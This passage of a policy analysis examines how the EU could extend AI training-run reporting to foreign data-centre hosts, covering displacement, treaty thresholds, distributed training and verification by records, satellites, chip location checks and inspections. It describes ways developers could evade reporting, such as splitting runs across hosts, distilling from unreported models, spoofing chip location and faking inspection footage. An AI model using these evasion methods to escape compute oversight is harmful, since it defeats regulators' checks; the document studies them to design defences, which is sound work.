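The software moves easily. If a half-trained model and everything needed to resume its training take up 10 terabytes, copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes a little over two hours. Training data are larger but still portable. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

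Building new capacity takes much longer, although the time varies. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first large cluster in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for power. A site that has to wait for a grid connection usually takes years.

US chip controls provide some evidence of displacement in AI itself, since many Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them in Southeast Asia. No study has separated the effect of the controls from the growth that would have happened anyway. These companies also had a much stronger reason to move than a reporting duty would give.

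Displacement should be small for a register of large clusters, larger for training notices and largest for a duty to halt.

When a developer that sells in Europe moves its computing, the Union loses only the host operator's records, because the AI Act still applies to the developer. If the developer sells nothing in Europe, the Union loses all the oversight it had.

### How much coverage would be left

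Suppose, using invented figures, that the signed hosts hold 60 percent of the relevant capacity, all of it in use, and that a third of the work there could move. If all of that work moved, the rules would cover 40 percent. But if the unsigned hosts have spare room for only 5 percentage points, effective coverage would fall only to 55 percent.

In general, the loss is whichever is smaller, the work that could move or the room elsewhere. In this example the unsigned hosts hold 40 percent of capacity and have room for 5 points, so an eighth of their capacity is free. If that fraction stays the same, coverage changes with the signatories' share as follows:

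| Signatories' share | Work that could move | Room elsewhere | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 11.3 | 6.7% |
| 40% | 13.3 | 7.5 | 32.5% |
| 60% | 20 | 5 | 55% |
| 80% | 26.7 | 2.5 | 77.5% |

A small group of signatories loses a third of its regulated work, while a group with 80 percent of capacity loses about 3 percent. The loss starts to shrink once the group's share of capacity passes about 27 percent, because below that the unsigned hosts have room for all the work that could move. Work covered by the first few agreements is therefore the most likely to move.

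The protection from a lack of spare capacity in unsigned hosts can also fade. If those hosts add 5 points of spare capacity each year and the signatories build nothing, coverage falls from 55 percent to 40 in three years. Companies would have more reason to build outside the agreement if customers were already waiting there. The Union should therefore look at where companies plan new data centres as well as how full the existing ones are.

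The result depends on which capacity counts as relevant. If every host outside the United States and China signed, the agreement would cover about 18 percent of the world's AI compute. The third of that work that could move would need 6 percent of world compute, and at the same rate of spare capacity, the two large countries would have about 10 percent of world compute free. All of the movable work could leave, and the rules would then cover 12 percent. Developers that could not use American or Chinese data centres would have fewer alternatives, since they could move only to unsigned hosts that would accept their business.

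### Which host to sign first

Suppose Malaysia, Brazil and India together earn 60 million euros a year in profit from developers that would move to avoid a training-notice rule. The work spreads evenly across the hosts without the rule, so each country starts with 20 million, and each has spare capacity for more.

- Malaysia signs first and loses its 20 million. Brazil and India now earn 30 million each.
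- Brazil signs next and loses 30 million. India now earns the whole 60 million.
- India signs last. The work has no reason to avoid anyone, so it spreads out again and India falls back to 20 million, a loss of 40 million.

If the Union compensated each host for its loss on the day it signed, it would pay 20 + 30 + 40, or 90 million euros a year. If all three signed together, no developer would have a reason to move between them, and the Union would owe nothing for lost customers. It would still have to cover each host's cost of compliance.

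The economists May Elsayyad and Kai Konrad made a similar argument about tax havens in 2011, and Johannesen and Zucman think their results support it. Elsayyad and Konrad prefer a "big bang", in which all the havens sign one agreement at once, to a series of separate deals.

The model agreement offers earlier signatories any better terms that later ones get, which makes a slow sequence even more expensive. Once India got 40 million, Malaysia and Brazil could claim the same for the same duties, bringing the total to 120 million. The Union could avoid much of this by making compensation temporary, so that Malaysia's payments ended once its competitors had signed and its customers no longer had a reason to stay away.

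**Signing the largest host first** removes the most capacity from the unsigned group in one step. But that host knows its signature is valuable, and the other hosts will expect whatever terms it gets. The UAE is an obvious candidate, but it has little reason to hurry, because Saudi Arabia competes for many of the same customers and would gain if the UAE signed alone.

Signing the most willing host first is easier and quicker. Norway already has a data centre register, and Malaysia is planning one. These agreements would show whether the forms and reporting channels work, but they would cover little capacity, and a willing host may have few customers to lose.

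Signing several hosts at once keeps them from undercutting each other, but the talks then move only as fast as the slowest government. Some hosts may also be willing to run a reporting system but unable to. Godar and Vergara note that many poorer countries remain outside the bank exchange because they lack the staff, money or data protection it requires. They suggest training and, for the poorest countries, an exemption from sending data in return. The Union could also offer training, but it could not exempt a host from sending notices, because it needs them.

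The best plan is probably to combine the last two. Norway and Malaysia could start with the register and customer checks, which should drive few developers away. Meanwhile, the Union would negotiate training notices with them and with the hosts that compete most directly, and all these hosts would start requiring the notices on the same day. A simultaneous start would matter most for a duty to halt, if any host accepted one.

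### Entry into force above a share of capacity

The Union could write the simultaneous start into the treaty. Training notices would become compulsory only when hosts with, say, 60 percent of the agreed group's capacity had ratified, so no government would have to take the risk alone.

In the example with Malaysia, Brazil and India, a clause that starts the notices only when all three have signed would remove the reward for staying out. India would keep its 20 million if it signed, and also if it refused, because the agreement would then not begin. Without the clause, India could earn 60 million by letting the others go ahead.

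Environmental treaties have used this method, with mixed results. A 2004 convention on ships' ballast water, which can spread invasive species, could enter into force only after ratification by 30 states with 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. It took 13 years to enter into force. The parallel is close because a shipowner can register a vessel under another flag, much as a developer can choose another host.

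A threshold can also give one government a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could not take effect until it was ratified by countries that together produced 55 percent of the rich countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the others could not reach that figure without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

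To keep the largest host from blocking the agreement, the Union should set the threshold low enough for the other hosts to reach it on their own. Suppose six hosts hold 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10 percent of the group's capacity. The agreement could start without the largest host at a threshold of 60 percent, because the others hold 70 percent, but not at 75 percent. A threshold based on world compute would be worse, since any figure above 28 percent would give Washington a veto.

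The parties also need to know how much capacity each host has. The best source would be the hosts' own registers, so these have to start immediately. The notices would follow once the registers show that the group has reached its threshold. The treaty should fix a date for the count, or a host that builds quickly could suddenly change everyone's obligations. If a large host later leaves and the group's share falls below the threshold, a review would be safer than ending the notices automatically, which would let one departure release all the others.

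### Duties that follow the developer

The signatories could attach a condition to the use of their data centres by developers that the AI Act does not reach. For example, an operator in Norway would rent a large cluster only to a developer that promised to report all its large training runs, wherever they took place. If that developer then trained its next model in a host state that had not signed, it would still have to notify Norway for as long as it rented there.

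A developer could avoid the condition by moving its computing out of every signatory state. That would be easy if only Norway had signed, but if the signatories held 60 percent of capacity, the developer would have to find all its machines in the other 40 percent. The condition therefore becomes harder to avoid as more states sign. It could also drive customers away from the first few signatories, so it should take effect on the same day as the notices.

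The treaty has to define the developer carefully, because of what happened with the Panamanian companies. The later bank exchange fixed part of that problem. When a company mainly holds investments, banks have to report to the countries where its real owners live, but they do not have to look for the owners of companies they classify as active businesses. For AI, the duty should fall on the company that controls the finished model, its parent, and anyone who pays for the training. Otherwise a developer could set up a new subsidiary that has no history and has made no promises.

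The parties could instead make the duty follow the operator, so that a company with data centres in Norway would also have to report large runs at its sites in other countries. American companies would be the main targets, since in 26 countries they were the only operators to which Richardson and colleagues could assign any investment value. One duty on a few companies could therefore cover data centres in many countries that had not signed. But the US government would probably object to foreign governments collecting American companies' records worldwide, and an operator could respond by leaving the small host that imposed the duty. A developer's promise about its own models would be easier to defend.

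### Training across several host states

Developers can split a training run across several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its Gemini model in several data centres at once. OpenAI said the same about GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and in November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated network that connects its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

Usually, each site trains on a different part of the data, then the sites combine their results and update the model. They repeat this many thousands of times, and the chips sit idle whenever the network is slow. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo that reduces this waiting by having each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its changes. In their test with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo needed 500 times less communication and the model was about as good.

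The method makes it more practical to train a model across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on three continents, processing 10^12 tokens, or pieces of text. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. The biggest companies also connect their own sites, but there is no public example of a developer spreading a very large run over several countries to avoid a rule.

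A developer could still use several hosts to stay below a reporting line. Under the model agreement, operators register any cluster above 50 million TPP. Suppose a developer rents three clusters of 17 million TPP, each a little over 1,000 H100 chips, from unrelated companies in Norway, Malaysia and Brazil. Together the clusters have 51 million TPP and could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 90 days, but none of the three operators would have to register its cluster.

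The signatories could count linked sites together, as the American rule of November 2026 does. A simpler test for training would be whether the sites work on the same model. Ownership should not matter, because the three companies in this example share only a customer.

None of these operators can see the whole run, so the developer has to report it. When it rents more than, for example, 10 million TPP in any signatory state, it should tell the operator whether other sites will work on the same model and how much computing it plans to use in total. Each operator then passes the notice to its own government with a shared reference number, so the governments can see that the three clusters belong to one run. If Brazil had not signed, Norway and Malaysia would still receive the developer's total for all three sites and could compare it with their own operators' records for two of them.

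The count should also include later stages of training. A developer could do the first stage in Malaysia and then do reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, in a country that has not signed. Suppose the first stage takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the second 4 × 10^24. The total, 1.2 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but Malaysia would not be told about the model if its rule covered only the first stage. The developer should therefore give notice before the first stage if it expects the total to exceed the threshold, and update the notice if its plans change.

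## Checking and enforcing rules on another state's territory

Under the model agreement, developers and operators report large training runs to the host, which passes the notices to the Union. Some notices will be late, incomplete or false. European officials cannot inspect sites without the host's consent, so the agreement has to settle in advance what evidence the Union may ask for and what happens when that evidence contradicts a report. The possible evidence ranges from the developer's own statements, which are not intrusive, to the findings of inspectors inside the data centre.

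### The developer's own reports

A developer can usually report its training runs without anyone else's consent. It knows things outsiders don't, such as the purpose of a run, the total computing planned across several sites and the results of safety tests. But it is reporting on itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, found that European, American and British rules have all relied on developers' compute figures without an independent technical way to check them.

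A developer can also stay below a threshold without lying. Suppose it trains a strong model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps that model in-house, and uses the model's answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A truthful report on the smaller model would show nothing unusual. The model agreement's notices would cover the first run, because they also apply to models that nobody plans to sell.

Notices would not catch a developer that improves a finished model without further training, by letting it compute for longer on each answer. In a later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari found that the main compute thresholds impose no duties at this stage. The paper rates 20 ways to oversee models in use, none of them as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

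### The operator's records

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies renting out computing power could help regulators by securing models against theft, keeping records of use, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They compare these companies to airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and to banks, which keep records and block illicit payments.

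The operator must agree to share its records, or the host must order it to. With a host law in place, the developer's consent is unnecessary. Operators already measure use because they bill for it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula for a customer's total:

FLOP = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

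Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. An operator that cannot measure it can use an agreed default. The operator adds up the figures for all its customers and checks that the sum matches the chip-hours it billed.

Records can also help distinguish training from inference. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. An operator cannot tell from records alone which data a developer used or whether it ran a safety test, and would have to look at the customer's code or data to find out.

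Customers can spread their work over several operators. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by splitting it into 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that operators share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. Records are weaker evidence when the developer owns the data centre, since the same company then reports as both developer and operator. In that case the host should compare the company's reports with electricity meter readings and the chip seller's delivery records.

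Governments have put only part of the idea into practice. An American executive order of October 2023 sought to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when they trained powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American chip rule of November 2026 brought back customer checks, but it does not require checks on what most customers compute. In the UAE, G42 is developing its own framework to show how customers use its machines, as part of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Cloud companies already act as enforcers, but mainly as a commercial practice, by suspending customers who break their terms.

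### The host regulator's findings

A host regulator can compel operators, grid companies and customs offices to hand over records, and can compare those records with each other. The Union needs only the host's consent to receive the results. The comparison could reveal a site that imported 10,000 chips but registered only 4,000. However, the regulator may not investigate thoroughly, because a host that finds a violation may lose a customer.

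The Union can do some of this checking from outside the host state. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At about 1 megawatt, a site's cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

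Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A deliberately hidden site could also be larger and still escape notice. The limit still matters because the model agreement has operators register clusters above 50 million TPP, which is about 3,160 H100s, or roughly 3 megawatts. Satellites could therefore miss sites three times as large as the smallest one the host should register. For sites that satellites miss, the Union depends on the host's records and on people who work at the sites.

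Rewarding and protecting witnesses may be the cheapest addition to enforcement. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines and forbid employers to punish them, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A host state could offer the same protection to engineers who report hidden training runs.

### Chip location checks

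Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key, so it can prove its identity when a server sends it a request. A location check measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal took at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within 200 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

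A chip's owner can delay its answer, which makes the chip seem farther away. Making it seem nearer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could do it by using faster private lines or taking over one of the servers. They still rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, and estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

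The chipmaker has to supply the location-checking software, and the owner can choose whether to switch it on unless a seller or government requires it. Nvidia is developing such software. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported chips within a year, with location checks as one option. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the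 annual defence package. It was not yet law.

If the bill passes, Europe will not automatically receive the location data. The host could require operators to share it, or the Union could ask Washington for it. The data would show whether a chip is where the register places it, but not what it computes. The checks also don't work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship, and they would not cover Chinese chips that lack the same feature.

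Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The Union could use its own delegations in host capitals for this, if their staff learned to recognise a swapped serial number.

### Joint or independent inspection

Inspectors need the host state's consent, and the host must also require the operator to let them in. In a joint inspection, the host's officials do the work and Europeans observe. In an independent inspection, an outside auditor or international body does the work. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers, check that machines are running and copy logs.

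Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If an operator has secretly removed 5 percent of its chips, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one missing chip.

Inspection visits can still fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, which alleges that the men fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying real-looking labels and that one of them posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check identities beforehand and test whether the equipment works. The Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal training, that regular visits give a company time to move things.

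Live video costs less than a physical visit, but a company could fake the footage with AI. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and visits as highly effective.

Inspectors who arrive after a run has ended cannot directly observe what the chips did, so the host should require operators to keep usage logs for them to examine for at least two years.

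### How ready the tools are

Ansari rated each of the 20 hardware methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and judged which suit domestic regulation, bilateral agreements and treaties. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research. The table lists nine of them.

| Method | Readiness | Grounds | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' usage records | Deployable | Companies already collect them for billing | Domestic |
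| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Simple for one operator, hard across several | Domestic |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | Cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing | Treaty |
| Software location checks | Near-term | Current chips can already prove their identity | Bilateral |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | No technical obstacle, but takes many staff | Treaty |
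| Counters inside the chip that limit or report FLOP | Needs research | No working prototype | Treaty |
| Proof of training, in which a checker reruns samples of the work | Needs research | No provably secure and efficient method | Treaty |
| Switching chips off remotely | Needs research; politically speculative | States will resist foreign control of their machines | Bilateral |
| Training that starts only after several governments approve it electronically | Speculative | No prototype | Treaty |

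The tools rival states would need most are the least ready. Ansari cites estimates that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. These readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along.

The gap matters less to the Union than it seems. Ansari uses "bilateral agreements" mainly to mean deals between states that do not trust each other, such as the United States and China. Under the model agreement, each host would apply its own law to operators on its territory, so it could use the tools that suit domestic regulation, most of which already work or soon will. The weak point of this arrangement is that the Union may not be able to trust the host.

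*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, considers how to check a state that wants to cheat. It divides the task into confirming that reported computing was what the developer claimed and confirming that no computing went unreported. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect the human layers to be available soonest and the technical ones to remain easy to evade until research advances.

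Later technical work has concentrated on sites inspectors already know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster, but excludes undeclared computing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for monitoring hardware in selected data centres. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a state could also disguise training as inference.

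### A disputed training run

In this invented case, a host has registered a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, or about 158 million TPP. The operator says customers use it to run trained models, and the host has reported no training run above 10^25 FLOP. But the grid company's records show that the site drew about 10 megawatts continuously for 60 days, which is what Koopmanschap and Barten would expect from that many chips under heavy load.

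The AI Office first calculates how much computation the cluster could have done. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at its peak, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds.

- Peak speed of the cluster: 10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 = 9.9 × 10^18 operations a second
- Total at 40 percent utilisation: 9.9 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 = about 2 × 10^25 FLOP
- Time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP: about 29 days

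Even at 20 percent utilisation, the cluster would have narrowly passed the threshold. But that means only that a reportable run was possible. If three customers had shared the chips equally, each would have used less than 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Scientific computing could also draw the same power. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power data would raise a false alarm, so the Union should ask questions before it accuses anyone.

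The host asks the operator to account, by customer, for all 14.4 million chip-hours that 10,000 chips provide over 60 days. The operator's records show that one customer used 12 million of them, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

The customer says it used the computing power for inference, answering the public's questions with a finished model of 100 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the estimate for training. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, the customer should have processed about 85 trillion tokens, but it has invoices for 5 trillion. The rest might be research or text that the customer generated for its own use, so the shortfall does not prove that it trained a model.

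The host and the Union then send a joint team to read the logs and check whether the chips worked on one job. It finds that 8,000 chips exchanged data continuously for 40 days, which looks like training. At 40 percent utilisation, this job comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The customer says that utilisation was only 35 percent, which would give 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

The agreement needs a rule for this disagreement, which could be to assume 40 percent utilisation unless the developer proves a lower figure with its own logs. The team should also ask what the customer planned, because the duty to notify applies when a developer or operator expects to pass the threshold, even if the run stops early. Finally, it should ask whether the developer continued training the same model elsewhere, since another 5 × 10^23 FLOP at a site in Brazil would take the total past the threshold.

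Each step needs a deadline. The host might have 30 days to answer the first questions, and the joint visit could follow by day 60. If the two sides still disagreed, three technical experts could decide by day 90. Each side would choose one expert, and both would agree on the chair. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The parties could make refusal itself a breach, so that a host gained nothing by keeping the logs secret.

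If the experts find that the run was reportable, the developer files a late notice with its test results and the host penalises whoever failed to report. The host itself has broken the agreement only if it knew about the run, ignored clear signs of it or obstructed the investigation.

### Sanctions under the agreement

Verification research mostly covers detecting violations. Baker and colleagues do not address how to respond to them, and neither do Koopmanschap and Barten, so the steps below rely on general treaty practice and the earlier examples.

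Consultation comes first because many discrepancies will be mistakes, such as a wrong chip count. Consultation should have a time limit, or a host could prolong the talks until the disputed model was in use.

The Union could then suspend benefits. The Commission can suspend a recognition decision on its own, but suspending a treaty requires a Council decision. The loss has to be large enough to deter the host. If hiding a customer brings a host 4 million euros and the chance of detection is one in four, the host must expect to lose at least 16 million if caught. Suspending a benefit worth 10 million a year for one year would not deter it, but two years would. If better inspections raised the chance of detection to one in two, a loss of 8 million would be enough.

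Excluding a model from the European market punishes the developer, and the Commission can do it only under the AI Act. A host state's failure to pass on a notice is not an offence by the developer. If a training run goes unreported, the Commission should therefore demand information and test the model. It could restrict the model if the developer had broken its own duties or the tests revealed a serious risk.

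Ending the agreement would be the last step. It would release the host from its obligations, and the Union would lose access to the host's register and notices. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a bilateral treaty lets the other side suspend or end it. In a treaty with many parties, expelling the offender normally requires the agreement of all the others. The model agreement should let the Union suspend its own dealings with one host, so that a neighbour friendly to that host could not block the suspension.

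### Hard cases

#### A state-owned operator

A regulator in Abu Dhabi would find it hard to report on G42, which the president's brother controls. The Union would need evidence that does not pass through the Emirati government, such as chip delivery records, location data and the records of foreign partners like OpenAI and Oracle. The joint committee could also choose the auditor and keep a sealed copy of the usage logs in a third country. Suspending benefits would work better than a fine, which the state would be paying to itself. The operator should waive any claim to state immunity in disputes over its reports.

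#### A developer that does not sell in the Union

A ban from the European market would not affect a Chinese company that trains in Malaysia and sells only in Asia, so the data centre operator has to enforce the rules. If a developer hid a training run, Malaysia could require the operator to refuse it new contracts until it filed the missing notice. This is milder than halting work in progress. The penalty would be stronger if every signatory refused the same developer, but a shared list would need a quick appeal process because a mistake could shut a company out of several countries at once. A developer that could get enough chips elsewhere would still leave.

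#### A third state's secrecy or export law

American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. European inspectors who read technical files at an American-run site near Abu Dhabi might therefore need an American licence. The European Union could ask the US government for standing permission and could limit inspectors to collecting names, chip-hours and totals.

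China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. The law could block a request for a developer's files in Beijing, but probably not one for the operator's logs in Johor. The reporting duty should therefore cover records held in the host state. Operators should send these records to the host's own authority, which can pass them to the Union. Many governments adopted this arrangement when American tax law conflicted with bank secrecy.

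Some conflicts will remain. In those cases, the host could forbid operators to accept large training customers whose use they cannot legally report. Operators would lose some business, but the problem would be settled before training began.

#### A host with too few inspectors

Malaysia has about 55 data centres in operation. If one inspection took four people 15 working days each, including preparation and the report, visiting every site once a year would take 3,300 working days, or 15 full-time inspectors working 220 days a year. A team of five could visit each site only once every three years. If only 12 of the sites had clusters above 50 million TPP, the same team could visit all 12 every year and have time left for disputes.

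Even the United States struggles to enforce its rules on another state's territory. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the enforcement problems at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely to a small budget and outdated technology. They recommend approved private auditors, but no system for approving them exists yet. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the operator chooses and pays them, so operators should pay into a common fund and the host state should assign the auditors. The Union could lend staff until the host state has trained its own.

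### Trade secrets and national security

Operators and developers will object that reports could reveal trade secrets. Heim and colleagues reply that regulators can learn the type and size of a job from information that providers largely have already, without seeing code or data. Even a notice limited to the date and size of a run could help a competitor, so the Union should show it only to a few named officials, none of whom has the job of supporting Europe's own AI industry. If the Union leaked a notice, the host should have the right to stop sharing until the problem was fixed.

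Safety rules may require proof of more than the size of a training run. To confirm that a developer used a certain dataset or ran a certain test, an inspector currently has to see the code or data. Secure chip features might one day let developers prove such facts without revealing the rest, but Ansari notes that current versions do not work across the many chips of a large training run. For now, the agreement should demand proof of a run's size and rely on the developer's word for much of what the run involved.

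Host governments will also refuse to open military sites. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention face the same objection, so the treaty lets states cover sensitive equipment while still showing that the site complies. The agreement could similarly exempt listed military sites from visits if the host counted their chips in its totals and banned commercial customers there. But a government could still train its own dangerous model at such a site, and neither the Union nor the other hosts would be notified.

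The Union should not ask for the power to switch chips off remotely, as some safety researchers would like, because a government that refuses to open a military site is unlikely to let foreigners shut it down. Customer records can help a government spy on companies or critics, so operators should report only customers above the agreed capacity, and the treaty should forbid all parties from using the records for any other purpose.
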